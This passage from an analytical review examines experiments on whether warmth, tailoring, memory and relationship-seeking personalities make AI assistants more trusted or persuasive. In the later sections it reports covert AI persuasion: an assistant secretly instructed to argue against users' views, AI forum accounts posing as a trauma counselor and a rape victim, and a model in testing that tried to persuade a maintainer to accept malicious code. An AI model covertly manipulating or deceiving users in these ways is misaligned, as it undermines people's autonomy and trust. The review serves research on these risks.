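This is weak evidence that similarity itself creates trust, because closeness depended heavily on which chatbot people got. Someone with the average traits of the participants would have a closeness score of 0.80 with the medium chatbot, 0.62 with the high one and 0.34 with the low one. People may have trusted the medium chatbot for other reasons and also happened to resemble it. Once Rahman and Desai accounted for which chatbot each person got, closeness explained only another 2.5 percent of the variation in trust, a borderline result. They did not measure whether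 trust made anyone more likely to accept the chatbot's suggestions.

Agreement can also raise trust, as it did when GPT-5 argued for opinions that people already held. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) found that this depends on the chatbot's manner. In the study, 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot that either kept a balanced position or shifted toward the user's view. Its tone was also either neutral or complimentary ("That is a very thoughtful concern").

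Coming around to the user's view made a neutral chatbot seem more authentic and raised trust in it, but had the opposite effects when the chatbot was complimentary. Praise itself still raised trust by making the chatbot feel more like a social partner. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept one friendly signal as sincere but become suspicious of several together.

If that is right, obvious flattery is partly self-defeating, and quiet agreement is the greater risk. Ines, the nurse from the earlier examples, might distrust an assistant that calls her doubts about the bus tax brilliant and then adopts them, but she might well trust one that adopts them matter-of-factly. A stored note of her opinion could easily produce that quieter agreement.

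People also seem to lose trust when a model agrees with something they can tell is false. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), a task-based experiment with 100 people, some used a model that gave wrong answers to match their apparent beliefs. They chose to trust it only 58 percent of the time and said they trusted it less afterwards, whereas people who used an ordinary model said they trusted it more. Sun and Wang's participants had no such errors to catch, because views on self-driving cars are a matter of opinion.

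### Does trust build up over many messages?

A single conversation might be too short for a personality to have much effect. In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, Hofer, Haag and colleagues (2026) looked for an effect that builds up over many messages. They asked 90 people to recall five situations from the past week, then showed them messages that GPT-4o might have sent at those moments to encourage physical activity. Eight versions of the system each decided whether to send a message. Half were given the person's Big Five scores and could adapt their style to them.

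Participants did not rate individual messages differently when the system had used their personality scores. However, people who happened to receive a larger share of these personalized messages gave better ratings overall on 14 of 17 measures, including how personal, appropriate and professional they found the messages. The positive ratings differed by about 0.4 points on a 7-point scale between the people with the smallest and largest shares.

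Hofer and colleagues suggest that rapport may grow through repeated contact, even if no single message stands out. That is possible, but their data are poorly suited to showing it. The share of personality-based messages ranged only from 40 to 57 percent. At about 26 messages per person, this is a difference of four or five messages:

26 × (0.57 − 0.40) ≈ 4.4

It would be surprising if so few extra messages changed someone's whole impression when people did not prefer them individually. The shares were also not random but depended on which versions decided to send a message, so some unmeasured difference between people could have affected both the shares and the ratings. And the 14 ratings are related and come from the same 90 people, so they do not confirm the result independently.

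Participants gave all their ratings in one session, for messages they had never received in daily life, so the study did not track whether rapport grew over time. It also did not measure trust or exercise.

### An assistant against the experts

The flood-barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues measured trust, persuasion and a decision in the same people. It compared their confidence in the experts and their risk-budget decisions before and after an assistant argued against the experts.

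Participants worked through a list of questions with the assistant, which ran on GPT-5.4, and could add questions of their own. The assistant gave prewritten arguments that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It never openly disagreed with the experts or recommended a decision, but it ended each answer by encouraging the participant to reconsider the budget. The experts and the assistant both offered opinions rather than facts, so the results could not depend on who was more accurate.

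The assistant was either warm or neutral, and it either tailored its explanations to the participant's background or did not. Between 100 and 103 people talked to each of the four versions. For Ines, a tailored answer might have compared the flood barriers' sensors to the monitors beside a hospital bed.

| Assistant | Confidence in experts before | After | Fall | Switched from approval to rejection |
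|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 66.5 | 55.0 | 11.5 | 60% |
| Neutral, tailored | 67.3 | 62.9 | 4.4 | 54% |
| Warm, not tailored | 66.6 | 62.6 | 4.0 | 58% |
| Warm, tailored | 68.7 | 60.5 | 8.2 | 56% |

The last column includes only people who had approved the budget at first.

The plainest assistant was the most persuasive. Yazan and colleagues estimated how much less the other versions reduced confidence in the experts, after adjusting for personality, knowledge of AI and how often people used chatbots:

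warmth alone: −7.16 points

tailoring alone: −7.06 points

both together: −7.16 − 7.06 + 11.25 = −2.97 points

The 11.25 is the interaction, the difference between the combined effect and the sum of the two separate effects. Without it, the warm, tailored assistant would have been 14.22 points less persuasive than the plain one.

These estimates are direct effects, which means that they compare people who gave the assistant the same trust ratings. To compare the versions as people actually experienced them, the researchers also fitted a model without trust. The figures for warmth, tailoring and their interaction then change slightly:

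−7.71 − 7.58 + 11.69 = −3.60 points

The difference of −3.60 points is not statistically significant (P = 0.285). Its 95 percent interval runs from −10.20 to 3.00, so the warm, tailored assistant may have been as persuasive as the plain one or much less so.

Yazan and colleagues offer several explanations for the pattern, none of which they tested. Praise and personal references may have made people suspect the assistant was trying to persuade them. Emojis can make a writer seem less competent in a formal setting. Tailored answers were also about 21 words longer, and the added analogies contained no information about the budget, which may have diluted the arguments.

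Length cannot explain the whole pattern, because tailoring added the same number of words to warm and neutral answers but reduced persuasion only in the neutral ones. Perhaps references to someone's hobbies seem odd unless the assistant is friendly.

The interaction could also be much smaller than this estimate. Averaged over the tailored and untailored versions, warmth made a difference of only −1.86 points (−6.50 to 2.78). The average for tailoring was −1.74 (−6.41 to 2.94). The interaction therefore depends on comparisons among four groups of about 100 people. It was also smaller than the smallest interaction the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting, and significant results in such cases tend to exaggerate the true effect. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that warmth or tailoring makes an assistant much more persuasive, but it is weaker evidence that they make it less persuasive.

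### Confidence and decisions

People's decisions changed far more than their confidence in the experts did. Across all versions, 291 people approved the experts' budget at first, and 166 of them (57 percent) later rejected it. Only 11 of the 116 who rejected it at first later approved it. Approval fell from 71 to 33 percent, but average confidence in the experts fell by only 7 points out of 100. Many people evidently rejected the budget while keeping most of their confidence in the experts.

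The situation favored the assistant because participants knew nothing about the project beforehand, had nothing to lose, and heard the assistant's case last. The experiment also had no control group that talked to an assistant about something else, so it can't show exactly how many people would have switched anyway. But if people had answered at random the second time, many more of those who first rejected the budget would have moved toward approval.

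The share of approvers who switched ranged from 54 to 60 percent, with no detectable difference between versions (P = 0.906). But with about 73 initial approvers per version, the smallest difference between two versions that the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting was roughly:

2.8 × √(2 × 0.57 × 0.43 / 73) ≈ 0.23

The experiment could reliably detect an effect of warmth or tailoring only if it changed the switching rate by about 23 percentage points or more. It would almost certainly have missed a five-point effect, which would matter a great deal in a product with a billion users.

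### Why trust did not explain the results

Researchers use the word mediation for an effect that passes through something else, such as a warm manner that persuades people by making them trust the assistant. They estimate it by multiplying two numbers:

effect through trust = change in trust caused by the design × change in persuasion per point of trust

If a design does not change trust, it cannot affect persuasion through trust, however strongly trust and persuasion are correlated.

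In the flood experiment, tailoring the assistant had almost no effect on how much people trusted it. Average emotional trust ranged from 4.44 to 4.60 out of 7 across the four versions, and competent trust from 4.79 to 5.09. Neither differed significantly between versions. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the neutral assistants were already warm enough. Tailoring also never involved agreeing with the user, so it may have given people little reason to trust the assistant more.

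Among people with equal emotional trust, confidence in the experts fell by 3.48 points more for each extra point of competent trust. Among people with equal competent trust, it fell by 2.94 points less for each extra point of emotional trust.

The calculation for the warm, tailored assistant shows how little this contributed. The numbers in brackets are the estimated changes in trust from warmth and from tailoring:

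through emotional trust: (0.031 − 0.132) × (−2.94) ≈ +0.297 points

through competent trust: (−0.068 − 0.197) × 3.48 ≈ −0.922 points

total through trust: 0.297 − 0.922 = −0.625 points

Adding this to the direct effect of −2.97 gives −3.60, the difference between the versions when the statistical model leaves out trust. Neither warmth nor tailoring had a statistically significant effect through trust.

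It would be easy to conclude that people follow an assistant they consider competent and resist one that merely makes them feel secure. Yazan and colleagues suggest something similar, that people are less likely to defer to a source that seems warm but incompetent. But the two ratings overlapped heavily, and separate estimates for two such similar measures are often unstable. Someone who rated the assistant one point higher on both would have moved only about half a point further:

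3.48 − 2.94 = 0.54 points

Overall trust in the assistant was therefore almost unrelated to how far it persuaded people.

The name "competent trust" is also somewhat misleading. The three questions were about whether the assistant was honest, had integrity and gave unbiased information, not whether it was good at assessing flood risks, so the result may reflect perceived honesty more than perceived ability.

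Competent trust also predicted the decision to reject the budget (P = 0.040), while emotional trust did not. However, participants rated their trust only after deciding, so the decision may have affected the rating. Measuring trust before the assistant made its case would help, but a stronger test would change trust directly, for example by telling a random half of the participants that the assistant had given good advice in the past.

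Some groups trusted the assistant less but followed it more, and others did the reverse. Participants who said they knew more about AI gave it lower ratings for competent trust but were more likely to follow it by rejecting the budget. More agreeable participants trusted it more on both scales but were less likely to reject the budget, perhaps because they were reluctant to go against the experts. In other experiments, people trusted GPT-5 less when it disagreed with them and trusted pessimistic charity chatbots less than optimistic ones, but neither was clearly less influential.

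### Arguing less with a machine

People may be open to a model's arguments for a reason that has little to do with trust. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and S. Jung, published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some that their partner was an AI chatbot and others that it was another participant. A language model wrote the replies in both cases and argued against the participant's starting view.

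People who believed they were talking to an AI were persuaded more. They also disagreed openly less often, used fewer words such as "but" and "however," and gave fewer reasons for their own position. Tomaino argues that this made them easier to persuade, because people who defend a view have to think of reasons for it and so become more attached to it. Similarly, participants in the GPT-4 debates tended to drift toward the side they had been told to argue.

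In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people. Many said it could not really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in its programming. They apparently stopped arguing because they saw no point in it, rather than because they trusted the AI and accepted what it said.

Three further tests support this explanation. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, and when they asked participants to try to change their partner's mind. It disappeared when participants received a message they could not answer. Tomaino reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is hard to compare them with the effects of other factors, such as the number of facts in a conversation.

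An earlier result from the GPT-4 debates is consistent with this. According to the PsyPost news report *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality*, people who thought they were debating an AI were more likely to change their opinions. But the experiment didn't assign that belief at random, and about 75 percent of those who faced GPT-4 recognized it as an AI. Some may have guessed because its arguments were unusually good.

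Other studies have found no such advantage. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), 200 people discussed controversial public policies in Hebrew and adopted the views of AI and human partners to a similar extent. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* covers a study in which talking to an AI weakened people's conspiracy beliefs whether or not they recognized it as an AI.

The topic could explain the difference. Anyone can think of reasons to prefer exercising in the evening, so whether people make the effort to do so may matter a lot. A conspiracy theory relies on factual claims, which an AI can rebut with evidence that most people can't readily answer. *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, varied the AI's instructions to see what made it persuasive. Telling it to avoid evidence and reasoned counterargument made it 7.17 points less effective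 (2.83 to 11.39). None of the other changes made a clear difference, including an instruction to be brief, which cut the average conversation from 1,226 to 588 words.

If Tomaino's explanation is correct, a more humanlike personality could make an assistant less persuasive. People might like and trust it more, but they might also argue with it as they would with a person, especially if it seemed willing to change its mind. The flood experiment could not test this, because participants had no opinion to defend and mostly asked questions. A better test would have a plain and a humanlike assistant make the same arguments on a subject people already have views about, then count how often they argue back.

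## Do the effects last, and do they appear outside experiments?

Opinion changes from a single conversation usually shrink a lot within weeks, and there is little sign so far that chatbots have changed many people's political views outside experiments. Both findings are weak evidence about the effects of memory and personality, which would develop over months of ordinary use. Few researchers have followed people for that long, and no one appears to have reported a long trial of whether memory makes an assistant more persuasive.

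Some effects fade faster than others. In the British experiments on conversation, roughly 40 percent of the effect remained after a month. In Hackenburg and colleagues' trial against expert persuaders, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) by the follow-up, or about 14 percent of the original. Neither the AI nor the professional fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. Beliefs in conspiracy theories may be an exception. In an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, conversations with GPT-4 reduced such beliefs by 20 percent, and the reduction was still there two months later (cited in Linch's 2026 essay for the research group Forethought, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*).

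### Moral judgments after two weeks

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, April 2026) reported that changes in moral judgment did not fade. The researchers recruited 53 people through the University of Hong Kong and asked them to rate on a 9-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their rating and four with a control chatbot that kept to non-moral subjects. They rated the acts again straight afterwards, and 47 of them did so again 14 to 16 days later.

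The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5, and for a stricter view if it was below 5.

| Chatbot | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Arguing for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Control (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Both persuasive conditions produced significant changes, and the control condition did not. Teng and colleagues say the effects grew over the two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings were not significant.

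Regression to the mean is a serious concern here, as it was in Eder and colleagues' experiment, because the chatbot always pushed people toward the middle of the scale. A natural drift toward the middle doesn't wear off, so it would look like a lasting effect. The control ratings in the table can't rule this out, because they mix high and low first answers whose drifts would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses did rule it out. Having the chatbot push some ratings away from the middle would test this more directly.

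Participants rated the two chatbots about equally likable (P = 0.119) and equally convincing (P = 0.434). Teng and colleagues infer that people did not notice the attempt to influence them. That goes somewhat beyond the data, since people can notice that a chatbot is arguing a case and still like it. But the ratings are another example of perceived persuasiveness not matching actual influence, because the control chatbot had not argued about the acts at all.

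The study also provides little evidence about the cause of any lasting effect. Teng and colleagues suggest that chatbots can tailor arguments more precisely than people can, but did not vary tailoring in the study. Ratings of how severely the wrongdoer deserved punishment changed only slightly and inconsistently.

### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking model

Kirk and colleagues studied repeated use directly in two trials with 3,534 UK adults in total. In the longer trial, 2,028 people talked to Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had one session and answered follow-up questions roughly a month later.

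A steering vector set how strongly the model sought a relationship with the user. Each participant used a model set to one of five strengths, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the ordinary model) to +1 (the most personal and sociable). Users could not easily undo the setting. In simulated tests, requests such as "talk to me like we're close friends" changed a strongly steered model's score by less than 0.25 points on a 10-point scale, compared with about 4 points for models with a personality prompt.

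The researchers also randomly assigned whether the conversations were about personal and emotional matters or UK policy, and whether the model had a memory. With memory, the model was given summaries of the earlier conversations and told to use them.

The table compares the versions with positive strengths to those with negative ones, averaged over the four weeks. All measures run from 0 to 100.

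| Measure | Difference, in points |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by the model | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the model | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Seeing the model as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

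Reliance here combines people's reports of wanting to discuss problems with the model between sessions and of having used its information or advice that week. The increase in reliance is small.

Enjoyment and attachment peaked at a relationship-seeking strength of about 0.5 and were lower at 1, perhaps because people are put off by a machine that claims a life of its own. Kirk and colleagues used ratings by GPT-4.1 to place the median model released in 2025 at 0.28 on the same scale. Ordinary assistants were therefore already more relationship-seeking than the neutral setting, and making them more so would at first have increased attachment.

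Enjoyment and attachment moved in different directions over time. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, partly because people had come to find the cold versions more engaging. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose by 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Most of that rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the model, so it may reflect the approaching end of the study more than a steadily growing bond. The feeling of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week.

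Kirk and colleagues see an early sign of dependency in this combination, with people wanting the model more while liking it less. They found the pattern in 23 percent of participants. That sounds alarming, but they classified people only by whether each measure went up or down, so small changes counted. Sadness rose for 68.2 percent of people and liking fell for 41.1 percent. If the two had been unrelated, the share showing both would have been:

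0.682 × 0.411 ≈ 28 percent

The pattern was therefore less common than expected by chance, and liking and wanting mostly rose and fell together. The comparison between versions is better evidence because people were randomly assigned to them. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one.

Talking with a relationship-seeking model for four weeks had no discernible benefit for people's emotional or social health. Compared with the cold versions, emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) and social health, which covered loneliness and social connection, by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). Mood was about 2.5 points better just after a conversation, but this advantage shrank over the month.

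Memory made little difference. Participants noticed it, rating how well the model seemed to remember them at 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 without memory. But they didn't find the model more likable, engaging or helpful, and their wellbeing was no different. They did see it as slightly more of a friend (3.0 points). The five-day Google DeepMind study had a similar result. People can also mistake a friendly manner for memory. Those whose model had no memory rated the relationship-seeking versions 13.2 points more personalized.

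Kirk and colleagues collected data on whether memory or a relationship-seeking manner made the model more persuasive, but they are keeping the results for a separate paper. In the policy conversations, the model argued for a proposal, and participants rated their support before and after. Every week, participants also discussed moral dilemmas and whether to donate part of a £5 bonus. The results could be the best evidence yet on the question, because the trial varied memory and personality independently over a month.

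They did publish results on one set of beliefs. People who spent the month with a relationship-seeking version became 4.9 points more inclined to think that AI systems are really conscious, while a single session had no detectable effect. But these versions simulated emotions and claimed to have had experiences, which many people would take as evidence of consciousness. The result doesn't show that a friendly assistant could change someone's mind about other topics, such as a bus tax.

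### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

A field experiment from November 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, comes closer to answering that question. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla point out that ordinary experiments could overstate the danger of AI persuasion, because they pay people to discuss a chosen topic, or understate it, because participants use an unfamiliar chatbot only once.

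The researchers therefore built their own assistant, with web search, voice and file uploads, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. They asked people who already used AI to bring a document from their usual assistant describing their preferences. After four weeks to get used to the new assistant, 3,160 people entered the experiment. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The others used the same assistant without these instructions. At the end, some of this second group also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

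| | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The main obstacle was that basic income seldom came up. Velez and colleagues had chosen the subject because it connects to work, money and AI, and they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. Even so, after five weeks only a third of the people with the secretly persuasive assistant had encountered it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60 percent had encountered the subject at least once.

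Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. If the hidden arguments had no effect on people who never saw them, the average effect on those who did was:

0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations

This is still about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The assistant could mention basic income only in passing, at most once in a relevant session, so even the people it reached heard far fewer arguments about it.

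The timing of the measurements also favors the open conversation. Velez and colleagues measured its effect within minutes, while some of the hidden arguments were weeks old when their effect was measured. If 14 to 42 percent of the open conversation's effect lasted a few weeks, as in the British trials, it would fall from 0.36 to between 0.05 and 0.15. The open conversation would probably still have the larger effect, but not necessarily ten times as large.

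In an earlier test on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which gave some of them a favorable view and others a balanced one. The favorable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. This suggests that a familiar assistant can have a moderately lasting influence on a subject its user is already discussing. People ask assistants about purchases, health and money far more readily than about basic income, so assistants may have many more chances to persuade them on those subjects, though the experiment did not test this.

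The study also did not compare people whose model had a memory with people whose model did not. It shows that familiarity, repetition and some knowledge of the user were not enough to make hidden political arguments powerful, but it does not show what each of these contributed.

### The case that attention is the bottleneck

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, had made a similar argument two months earlier in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026). He accepts the experimental results but calls persuasiveness the easy part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still.

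*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates these two steps, calling them receiving a message and accepting it. Simon cites the paper's estimate that a chatbot campaign would cost $48 to $75 for each voter it persuades, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving of a quarter to a half would be useful to a campaign but not revolutionary. The conversation costs very little, so most of the expense is presumably in reaching people.

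People may also refuse to take part. Only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk about politics with an AI, according to 虎嗅网's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looks for effects in the US midterm elections of November 2026 and finds none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90 percent of it on the Republican side. If the ads had worked, he argues, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from 1.7 percent of them, and only 10 to 20 percent of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is two or three of every thousand voters texted.

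Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models described five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

The text-message figures are good evidence for the attention problem, at least for that campaign. The election results are much weaker evidence. Most of the money went on ads, which don't allow the back-and-forth that makes chatbots persuasive, and Republicans might have done worse without them. A four-point polling error could also easily hide an effect of one or two points.

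Tadepalli limits his argument to direct political and social media persuasion. None of his cases involves an assistant that someone uses every day and that remembers them. Such an assistant already has its user's attention, so we can learn little about it from evidence about strangers who ignore a text message.

### Why influence through an assistant would be hard to see

Linch shares the doubts about real-world influence and gives them more weight than the experimental results. But Linch also argues that experiments may understate what models can do, because researchers normally can't let them lie. In OpenAI's own tests, raters placed GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human replies on r/ChangeMyView. In the Zurich experiment on the forum itself, the AI accounts, some of which posed as a trauma counselor or a rape victim, reached the 98th percentile. The comparison is uneven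 because the Zurich software posted only its best drafts, and its figure is based on people who changed their minds rather than on raters' scores.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that known cases of AI influence don't show how effective that influence is. Its overview *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists false identities that state-linked groups built to get people hired, extremist recruitment, and an incident in testing where a model tried to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code.

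The cases that become public are also likely to be the clumsy ones. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and users noticed at once. An assistant that gave slightly more space to one side of an argument when users asked about it would leave no ad spending to trace or strange posts to report. Velez and colleagues knew who had the altered assistant and what it was arguing for, yet their seven weekly surveys detected no effect and their final survey barely detected one. Polls and election results would not detect a shift of that size.

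The absence of visible effects is therefore weak evidence that everyday assistants have no influence, though it doesn't suggest that they have any. The trial also limits how large a hidden political effect is likely to be, at least for brief mentions over two months.

Memory tends to make assistants agree with users, and election results would be even less useful for detecting the effects of that agreement. If assistants made supporters and opponents of the bus tax more confident in their views by the same amount, average support would stay the same and nobody would change their vote.
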